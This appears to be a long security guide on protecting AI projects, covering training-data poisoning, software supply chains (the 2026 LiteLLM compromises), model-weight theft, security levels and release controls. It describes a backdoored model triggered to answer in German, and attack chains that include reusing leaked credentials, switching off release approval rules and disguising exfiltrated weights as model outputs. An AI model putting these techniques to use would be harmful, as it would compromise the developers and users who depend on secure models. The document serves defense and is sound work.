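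Testing a suspect batch of training data requires mixing it with the usual clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that researchers poisoned to answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. With 30,000 training examples, the attack worked best when 30% were poisoned, producing German 58.7% of the time, but it never worked when all of them were poisoned. A company that trained a model on the suspect batch alone could wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless.

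Even a well-designed comparison will miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the trusted letters. Comparisons are much better at detecting poisoned data that makes the model worse at its ordinary work.

### Which requirements prevent poisoning

Suppose the insurer learns in September that a labelling contractor has been marking urgent letters as routine since March. If it kept dataset versions but no record of who labelled each letter, it can go back to February's version and lose six months of letters. If it also recorded who labelled each letter, it can remove the contractor's labels from September's version, have someone else relabel those letters and retrain the model.

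A known good version predates the tampering or excludes the tampered source. The insurer can't identify one until it knows when and where the tampering began, so it should keep old versions for at least as long as an attack might go unnoticed, perhaps two years. Erasure requests apply to those versions too, so each version needs a list of the record numbers the insurer has since removed. The original downloaded model must also be available, because continuing training from a poisoned checkpoint could preserve the backdoor.

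A large laboratory is much less free to repeat its training runs because they are long and expensive, and further training on clean data may not undo the tampering. The people who manage the released model decide whether discovered tampering justifies retraining, but they can consider it only if the earlier data still exists.

| Requirement | Can it prevent poisoning? | How it helps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
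| Restricted write access | Yes, against people without permission to change the data | Limits the number of suspects |
| Hashes fixed at collection | Yes, against changes made after collection, if the pipeline rejects mismatches | Show which items changed |
| Delay before using web data | Partly, where editors repair pages quickly | Gives little help |
| Supplier checks and limits on each contributor | Partly, since a careful attacker can pass them | Limit how much one contributor can have affected |
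| Filters and random checks | Partly, and mostly against crude poison | Can search for similar items once someone has found an example |
| Comparison with a trusted set | Partly, against poison that worsens ordinary performance | Helps to test the retrained model |
| Source and date for each item | Only by letting the company refuse or check risky sources | Finds everything from a bad source |
| Versioned datasets | No | Preserve data from before the attack |
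| Ability to retrain | No | Replaces the poisoned model |

Only restricted write access and enforced hash checks reliably block the changes they cover, and both protect data only after it has arrived. The most dependable defense against a malicious contributor who is allowed to supply data is to leave that source out. An insurer training a model on its own letters can often do this, because its own clerks could label them. A laboratory that needs billions of web pages can't know who owns them all, so it should put most of its effort into recording sources and keeping versions. It should use its most closely vetted data for the last stages of training, where the datasets are small enough for people to check.

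## Third-party code, downloaded models and the build process

An attacker can also tamper with the code that loads the insurer's frozen dataset and trains the model on it. The insurer's staff wrote very little of that code, and most of it came from people they have never met.

### What the software supply chain includes

The software supply chain of a model project is everything from outside that goes into the model or helps to build it, together with the automated system that puts the parts together. For the insurer, it includes:

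- packages, which are libraries of code that programmers install from a public store such as the Python Package Index (PyPI)
- containers, which bundle a program with the operating system files it needs
- development tools, such as code editors, coding agents and security scanners
- pretrained models, including the one the insurer fine-tunes
- datasets, some of which come with scripts that download and unpack them
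- the build system, which fetches the parts, tests the code and produces what the insurer releases

Each of these can run code with the permissions of the person or job that uses it. Companies easily overlook development tools such as scanners, because these leave no trace in the finished product.

Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, so a data scientist might ask for a dozen and receive 150. According to the security firm SOCRadar, LiteLLM, the library at the centre of the Mercor breach, could be installed as a dependency of the experiment tracker MLflow and of several tools for building AI agents. A company could therefore be running LiteLLM without anyone having chosen it.

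Loading scripts are the easiest item to do without. Hugging Face's dataset library stopped supporting them in 2025, though older versions still run them. The insurer can require outside data to come as plain tables or text.

### Model files that can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these instructions call functions chosen by whoever made the file. Python runs them while loading the file, before anyone has given the model any input. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, relied on pickle for years, and many downloadable models still come in that format.

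Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A short header at the start of the file lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow it. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to make the program call a function.

PyTorch has also made loading pickle files safer. Since version 2.6, released in early 2025, it has by default refused most function calls when it loads a file, allowing only those on a list. Users of earlier versions could switch on the same restriction, but researchers found a way around it, which version 2.6 fixed. The restriction is useful as a second barrier, but a format that contains no instructions is the better choice because it needs no list of permitted calls.

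Some models need their own Python code to define their structure, and a user who lets the loading program run that code is still exposed to malicious code, even if the weights are in the safetensors format. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

The insurer could require training and production jobs to load weights only from formats that cannot carry code, and to run code supplied with a model only after a colleague has reviewed it. Each quarter, an engineer could test this by trying to load a harmless pickle file in the pipeline and keeping the log of the rejection. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can convert it on a disposable machine with no secrets or network connection.

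### Hashes, signatures, build records and bills of materials

Organisations use four safeguards to check what they receive from outside. Suppliers often mention them together, but they answer different questions.

| Safeguard | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | Who made the file, and whether it was sound at the time |
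| Signature | Someone with control of the signing credential signed this exact file | Whether that person was entitled to, and what the file does |
| Build record | According to the build system, it made this file from the stated source in the stated way | Whether the source was harmless and the build system honest |
| Bill of materials | The supplier lists these components and versions | Whether the list is complete, and whether the components are safe |

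A supplier signs a file by combining the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything, so some suppliers no longer store one. Sigstore, one of the open-source projects that OpenSSF wants to extend to machine learning, lets a build system sign with a credential that lasts only minutes and records each use in a public log.

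A build record, or provenance attestation, is a signed statement about how a build system made a file. The main framework for these records is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service must create and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with each other and to prevent build steps from accessing the signing credential.

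A build record for the insurer's model could list the downloaded model, the dataset version, the training code and the cluster. Repeating the training run is unlikely to reproduce the weights, so it is not a dependable way to check the record, and anyone relying on the record has to trust the pipeline that generated it.

A bill of materials is most useful when a package turns out to be malicious, because a company with complete lists can find every affected system in minutes. But the list normally covers what is inside a product, so it can miss the tools used to build it. The first LiteLLM compromise came through one of those tools.

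### March 2026: a compromised scanner

LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security, to look for known flaws. Intruders had already stolen credentials from the Trivy project. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that the Trivy team announced the theft on 1 March and replaced some but not all of the credentials. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used its remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related component, so projects that used a label to request an old version received new, malicious code.

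JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's* found that LiteLLM's build system always installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner without checking its hash. A malicious version exposed a token for publishing on PyPI, which the attackers used on 24 March to upload two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process and left its source code untouched.

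Accounts differ on how long the two malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The download figures fit the longer period better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version available. A company checking whether it was affected should search the longer period.

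The number of organisations exposed is less certain. The security firm CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is not a count of victims. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's warning that the figures need independent verification. Another firm, StepSecurity, counted 2,186 organisations and 78,330 secrets, according to Corgea (2026).

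The scanner probably caused most of the damage, although headlines attributed all of it to LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were in the captured files before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, which leaves roughly 125 whose exposure could have started with LiteLLM.

### October 2026: a compromised release pipeline

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

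An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. The agent tool needed access to GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code, to propose changes. Its access token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. The attacker took the token, gained control of every repository, and then ran build-system jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

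The attacker next tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository. The pipeline's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

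The pipeline published the malicious version at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00. PyPI downloads stopped at 13:23, but the containers stayed available until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of affected companies is probably much lower, since one build system may download the same package many times a day. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

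The malware started whenever Python did, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM, so reinstalling a clean version was not enough. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the project's first report, advises users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling and to replace every secret accessible from the machine.

### What each failure suggests as a requirement

| Failure | Requirement | Evidence |
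|---|---|---|
| Trivy and LiteLLM each left an exposed credential working | Any credential that may have leaked stops working within four hours | Log of a failed login with the old credential |
| LiteLLM's build system ran the newest scanner unchecked | Build tools run only if they match the hash of an approved version | Monthly test with an altered tool |
| The scanner could reach a publishing token | No build step that runs outside code can read a publishing credential | Test in which a dummy scanner tries to read one |
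| The agent tool held the owner's token | Each automated tool has its own account, limited to the repositories it needs | Quarterly review of every token's permissions |
| One owner could switch off the release rules | Changing a release rule takes two people with physical security keys | Attempt by one owner to change a rule alone |
| LiteLLM relaxed release approval in a busy week | Any weaker approval rule is a recorded exception with an end date | Weekly comparison of current and approved settings |
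| The people who could remove containers were asleep | Someone on duty can withdraw a release within 30 minutes | Timed drill at night |
| Users installed the newest version automatically | Every install matches a list of approved versions and hashes | Attempt to install a version that isn't on the list |

Both compromises depended on a credential that its owners knew they had exposed. Replacing secrets is tedious, and a team that has deleted the leaked file can easily think it has fixed the problem. The evidence listed in the table is therefore a failed login with the old credential, because a ticket marked "done" would not have caught LiteLLM's mistake.

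The requirement for two people to change a release rule is hard to meet, because code hosting services generally let an organisation's owner override its rules. A practical substitute is to keep very few owner accounts, never give their tokens to a program, and alert several people whenever anyone uses one of these accounts.

After the March incident, LiteLLM changed how it released packages. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia described a new pipeline that separated testing from release, signed its containers and no longer used long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI. These changes made it much harder to upload a package without going through the pipeline, but in October the attacker used the pipeline itself.

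### Why the October release had a valid signature

LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong, for reasons that apply to any signed software:

1. A valid signature shows that someone with control of the signing system signed this exact file.
2. LiteLLM's signing system signed whatever the release pipeline built.
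3. The pipeline built whatever code its settings pointed to, once two authorised accounts had started and approved the release.
4. On 21 October, the attacker controlled the settings and both accounts.

The attacker could therefore get a valid signature on any code without stealing the signing key or breaking the cryptography. LiteLLM replaced its key on 23 October and in November switched to signing without a stored key. The switch prevents later theft of a stored key, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the pipeline would have requested a short-lived credential and signed the malware with it.

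A customer who concludes that a signed file is harmless is also assuming that nobody who could influence the pipeline was malicious, careless or impersonated, because the signature does not show this.

Signatures are still worth checking. If LiteLLM had been signing its packages in March and customers had required a signature from the official pipeline, they would have rejected both malicious versions, because neither went through that pipeline. PyPI says build records likewise let users notice when a release did not come from the usual process.

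A build record might have exposed the October attack, since the malicious code came from an unfamiliar repository. But the record would have had to name that repository, and customers would have had to compare it with the one they expected. An attacker with the owner's token could also have put the code in the official repository, and the record would then have looked normal.

So the insurer needs protections that still work when a trusted supplier signs something harmful.

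**Fixed versions.** The insurer's build should install from a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers isn't a lock file, because it has no hashes. In March, LiteLLM's official container was unaffected because it used fixed versions. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in October, people who requested the container labelled "latest" or "main-stable" got the malicious one. The redirected Trivy labels show that even an exact version label can be unsafe without a hash.

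Pinning package versions protects the insurer only until someone updates the list, and that person could pick a malicious version an hour after its release. Installation tools can reduce this risk by refusing versions published too recently. PyPI gives three days as an example, and even one day would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases. The delay works only if someone else examines new releases in the meantime. In March, PyPI acted after 13 reports from users, and there might have been fewer if every user had waited. But security researchers also scan new packages without installing them for real work, so releases would still be examined if everyone delayed. A delay does little against malware that stays hidden for months.

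Someone independent of the supplier should examine what changed in an update. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns of packages that don't match their published source code, and simply comparing the two would have revealed the March tampering. A large laboratory can go further and build important packages from source on its own machines. The insurer can't read 150 packages, so it should focus on those that could reach customers' letters or secrets and pay a scanning service to watch the rest. It can also run each update on an isolated machine with dummy keys and check whether anything tries to send them out.

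**Build machines should hold few secrets**, so that malware finds nothing worth stealing if all the other measures fail. Deleting password files is not enough, because according to Cornelißen, the October malware also requested the rented machine's own credentials from the cloud provider's internal service. The insurer should therefore give its build machines very limited cloud permissions. An egress list would also help, because the malware sent what it collected to a look-alike web address that no build needs to contact.

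### When a security fix can't wait three days

Delaying an update also delays any security fixes it contains. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* describes a flaw in how LiteLLM checked users' keys, which let outsiders insert commands into its database queries. The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A company that required a three-day wait before installing the fixed version, 1.83.7, would have spent those days running software with a publicly known flaw.

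Delaying upgrades is probably becoming riskier. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out an attack before users have had time to upgrade. LiteLLM now gives some organisations fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities privately before it publishes them.

This is a good argument against applying the same delay to everything, but most releases fix nothing urgent. PyPI notes that two popular programs for updating packages, Dependabot and Renovate, already skip the delay for security updates by default. The insurer could do the same for real security fixes, provided that it doesn't rely only on the supplier's description of a release, since an attacker who controls the release can write "urgent security fix" in the notes. October's events are also a reason to be careful with rushed releases,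 because LiteLLM had weakened its approval rule to get fixes out faster.

The insurer's rule might read:

*A release less than three days old may enter the build only if a published advisory describes a flaw that affects the insurer, and two people approve the release after comparing it with the previous version. It runs first on a machine without real secrets.*

The advisory should come from a source other than the package itself, ideally a public database that outside researchers also check. If the supplier offers a version that changes only the faulty part, the insurer should prefer it to one that also adds features, because two people can read a forty-line change in an hour.

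The urgency of a fix depends on who can reach the flaw. The insurer's training jobs accept no outside connections, so an attacker would have trouble using the LiteLLM flaw against them, and a three-day delay adds little risk. If a LiteLLM server is open to the internet, the insurer should take it offline or restrict it to known users within hours, which also leaves time to review the fix.

Private early fixes need the same treatment. Hardly anyone outside the supplier has examined a fix that is still secret, so the customer has to rely even more on its own comparison and its test with dummy keys. A point in favour of such arrangements is that customers on LiteLLM's separate enterprise release escaped the October attack.

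## Protecting model weights from theft

The LiteLLM malware stole passwords and keys, which their owners could cancel, but nobody can disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. Anyone with the file can keep running the model on any suitable computer, and the developer can't see what the thief does with it.

Weights also concentrate an unusual amount of value in one asset. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes them as the product of a developer's computing, data and research, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, apart from the weights, needs only machines to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its internal structure), which the weights may reveal.

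Weights are also easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not a terabyte of numbers. Most people who work with a model need only its outputs, so they can do their jobs without access to the weight file.

According to RAND, the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public forum.

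### Theft, distillation and extraction of training data

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can remove its safeguards. Someone without the weights can imitate the model through distillation, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This takes computing power and usually a decent model to start from.

RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, and a proposed US law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, mentioned in IAPS's *Scaling Securely*, also calls it theft. But the defences against distillation have little in common with those that protect weights. Securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from collecting the model's answers to train another model, because the company sells those answers. The company has to rely on identity checks, limits on each account and detection of suspicious patterns of questions.

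An attacker who extracts training data steals text the model has memorised, such as the insurer's letters, rather than the model itself. They can try this by querying the model and reading its answers, or by running a stolen copy, where nothing limits the number of attempts.

Someone can also use a model without permission and without access to its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. A company can revoke that kind of access the same day.

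### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers a system should withstand. The measures are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
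| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

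Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it, so that even the machine's administrators can't read it.

No security level guarantees protection. RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" thwart the attackers, and SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Strength in one area also can't make up for weakness in another, since even a perfect firewall won't stop a cleaner from walking out with a drive.

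The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the lower security levels and disagreed sharply on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights had to be cut to the low tens of people. SL4 is therefore a rough expert judgement, and a requirement only to "meet SL4" is hard to audit. The requirement should name the attackers and list the measures.

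The insurer could reasonably aim for SL2, plus a few SL3 measures against curious or disgruntled staff. According to the newsletter, the leading laboratories are at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to theft by governments.

### Recent work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the laboratories, has since begun writing a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

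The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted drives. This may rule out training one model across several sites, a problem the draft leaves open. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

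The draft calls for some hardware that doesn't exist yet. Its AI chips must be able to keep data from the computer they are plugged into, and current commercial chips don't meet that requirement. The group wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it in place within six months.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that SL5 facilities can be built today with proven technology. These facilities would run only finished models, using fixed software and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training is harder to protect this way because researchers keep changing the code.

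### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission publishes, spells out measures for the "adequate" security that models with systemic risk need. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory first states a security goal, which names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. The measures for unreleased weights then include:

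- a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored
- controls and alerts against copying to devices the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- hardened interfaces, which only approved people and programs can use, with a review of who has access at least every six months
- background checks on staff and contractors who could get at the weights
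- independent security reviews and simulated attacks

A register of every copy of the weights is probably the best place to start, since a company can't protect copies it has forgotten. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A company could require that *every copy of unreleased weights, including checkpoints and backups, appears in the register with an owner and a deletion date*. To check that the register is complete, someone who hasn't seen it could search all company storage each month for files large enough to be weights, then compare the results with the register.

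The chapter's main weakness is that the signatory largely chooses its own goal. A company could aim to stop only criminals and insiders, carry out every measure properly and still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service. The chapter limits this by requiring the goal to reflect the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. It also states that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art".

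### What the laboratories have promised

Google DeepMind's commitments are the easiest to compare with an outside benchmark because they use RAND's security levels (SLs). The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

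The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". It lists types of control for High models, such as layered defences, access management and independent audits, but assigns no RAND level. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to stop developing it until the company had specified good enough safeguards.

Anthropic introduced its conditional commitments in 2023, and they triggered stronger protection for Claude Opus 4, called the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic designed this standard partly to stop the theft of weights, mainly by non-state attackers. The current version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for external review of the reports. Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as public targets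 on which it will grade itself, so they bind it less than the old commitments did.

All three companies allow for changes in response to competitors. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on competitors, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind has warned that what it adopts may depend on what others adopt. A competitor's decision could therefore weaken the commitments that customers and regulators rely on.

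### What an egress limit achieves

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy it out in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, and the intruder would have to go unnoticed that whole time to get the full model.

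A limit on outgoing traffic gives defenders time, which helps only if someone is watching. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce such limits, so that they hold even if an intruder controls the software.

An attacker could copy the weights in less than 93 days. Storing each weight in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, cuts the time to 46 days. Using ten exits, each with its own 1 megabit limit, cuts the original 93 days to nine. The limit should therefore apply to the total: *all routes out of the environment that holds the weights together carry less than a tenth of the weights' size in any 30 days*. A full copy would then take at least 300 days, or 150 at half a byte per weight. A tester with administrator rights could check this by trying to send out a large file of random numbers.

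An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive, and it does little to protect smaller secrets. The insurer's 200,000 letters come to about 400 megabytes of text, which would take under an hour to send out at 1 megabit per second. Its model, with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, would take about a day and a half. A strict list of permitted destinations would protect the insurer better than an egress limit.

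RAND's experts disagreed strongly about egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system. Some called them an incredibly useful tool, while others said that they didn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Their usefulness depends on how much data has to leave in normal operation. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that cross the boundary. That is plausible for a training cluster, but a service that sends a million people 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes per token, needs 1.6 gigabits per second for the answers alone. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use all that capacity would have a terabyte in 83 minutes. The draft suggests sending less data, for instance by removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves the enclave.

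### The Linwei Ding case

An egress limit would hardly have slowed Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Even at a megabyte per page, the upload would have taken about four and a half hours at 1 megabit per second. During the same period, Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

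In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned the associated business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

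The files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They contained trade secrets, not model weights, and trade secrets need different protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that such know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of it.

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet the uploads went on for nearly a year. The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding pasted material into a notes program and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. A scanner that looks for copies of known files could miss those PDFs. A better requirement is to block work devices from uploading files to any personal storage account, including one on the company's own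 cloud service. Companies could also review what departing employees have opened and uploaded over at least the previous year.

### Does strict protection slow research?

Critics of the higher security levels argue that strict protection defeats its own purpose. They say research needs quick and broad access to the weights, so limiting who can work with them slows it down. A slower laboratory then falls behind less careful rivals, and the best model ends up in the least secure company.

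RAND says that security level 4 (SL4) requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. But it thinks well-designed interfaces can remove much of the conflict between security and productivity by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them.

Experiments on smaller models can run outside the enclave, but fine-tuning the best model or studying its internal workings has to happen inside it. Some of this work is meant to make the model safer, so slowing it down is a drawback of strict protection.

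How much these protections would slow research is largely guesswork. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not handle the volume of data in AI clusters, and that stopping work to contain a break-in wastes expensive computing time.

The premise about rivals is the weakest because it leaves out the effect of theft on a laboratory's lead. Suppose a laboratory is nine months ahead and strict security slows it by 10%. After a year, the security has reduced its lead by about 1.2 months, whereas a theft by its nearest rival could eliminate all nine. Considering only the lead, the security is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 13 percentage points. These figures are invented, and they somewhat overstate the loss from theft, since a thief gets the model but not the staff who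 know how to improve it. They also exclude any harm to the public, which would favour more security.

Competition can still discourage investment in security, because a company that pays for strong security on its own bears all the cost while the public gets much of the benefit. RAND has acknowledged that competitive pressure makes self-regulation doubtful, but also that overly strict rules could limit innovation and shut out small firms. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

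The critics have a good case against moving every model into an SL5 facility now, but a poor one against a register of copies, a short access list and two-person approval, which place little burden on researchers. Their argument also doesn't justify delaying the design of buildings and chips that take years to produce, because a laboratory that waits until it needs them will have no way to get them sooner.

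### When a developer publishes its weights

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model after its release. The Code of Practice also ends its security duties for a model when it is published, and exempts models less capable than one already public. If a laboratory uses a model with a trillion weights to make one with 70 billion, and releases the smaller one for anyone to download, neither source would call for securing the smaller model after that.

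| Requirement | After publication of the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Encryption, access lists and a register of copies for the published weights | Falls away |
| Egress limit | Falls away, unless unreleased weights are in the same environment |
| Integrity of the official copy | Remains, because other companies will build on it |
| Confidentiality of the training data | Remains, and needs stricter testing |
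| Protection of the larger model and unreleased checkpoints | Remains in full |
| Security of the cluster, code and secrets | Remains |

All protections on the weights remain necessary until the model is released. A final test might show that the model gives dangerous help with weapons, and the laboratory can cancel the release only if nobody has already leaked the weights. Publication is as irreversible as theft, so it should require approval from two people who have read the test results.

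After releasing a model, the laboratory can't stop people from altering it and passing it on under a similar name, but careful users can recognise the original by its signed hashes. The laboratory also has to keep intruders out of the account it uses to distribute the files.

Unreleased checkpoints are easy to forget. A checkpoint saved before safety training may answer questions that the published model refuses. If the published model's weights are public, leaking that checkpoint might add little risk, because researchers can often remove the refusals from public weights. But an early checkpoint could be considerably more harmful than the published model if the laboratory kept dangerous material out of the later stages of training or tried to make the model unlearn it.

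Training data for a published model needs more care than data for a private one. Anyone can query a published model without limit, including with extraction methods invented after the laboratory tested it. If someone gets a private model to reproduce a patient's letter, its owner can quickly withdraw the model, but copies of a published model will remain on other people's computers and can still reproduce the letter. The laboratory should therefore leave such letters out of the training data.

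## Releasing, monitoring, retraining and retiring models

Unlike a laboratory that has published its weights, the insurer controls which version of its model people run, because it keeps the model on its own machines. It decides this each time it releases, retrains, restores or retires a version. For security purposes, model operations is this series of decisions, and each one needs a rule about who or what may make it.

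Companies usually review software when a programmer changes the code. The insurer's pipeline can produce a new model from new letters alone, so that rule would not trigger a review even if the new version treated burst pipes quite differently. Editing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. ETSI recommends an audit log of changes to prompts and other settings. The insurer should treat any change to the weights, prompt or settings as a new version.

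### From registry entry to approval

Each registry entry should link the weights to the code, dataset version and training run that produced them. The pipeline should write the entry itself, because a data scientist filling in a form will sometimes pick the wrong dataset. A model trained by hand in a notebook will have no such entry, and the release program should reject it.

Many model registries let users attach a movable label such as "production" to a version. If the release program fetches whichever version has the label, anyone who can move the label can release a model. Moving the label should therefore require the same permission as a release. To test whether a live model can be traced through the registry, an engineer could take the weights from a live machine and try to find the code, data and training run that produced them using only the registry.

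Security tests come next. ETSI requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes an approval process combining automatic evaluations with manual review. The insurer's tests would include an extraction test, a comparison on trusted letters and a set of letters worded to mislead the model.

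The person who trains a model should not be able to release it. Even an honest data scientist who has spent months on a model wants it to pass, and an attacker who steals their account should not be able to put a model into service. The release team should run the tests itself in the evaluation environment, because separating the roles gives little protection if the approver sees only scores supplied by the trainer. In a team of two, each person can approve the other's models.

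### Loading, logging and alerts

The release program's hash check proves that the right files reached the server, but someone could change them afterwards, and the server rereads them whenever it restarts. The insurer should therefore repeat the check each time the model loads. OpenSSF likewise recommends that the target environment be able to check signed files.

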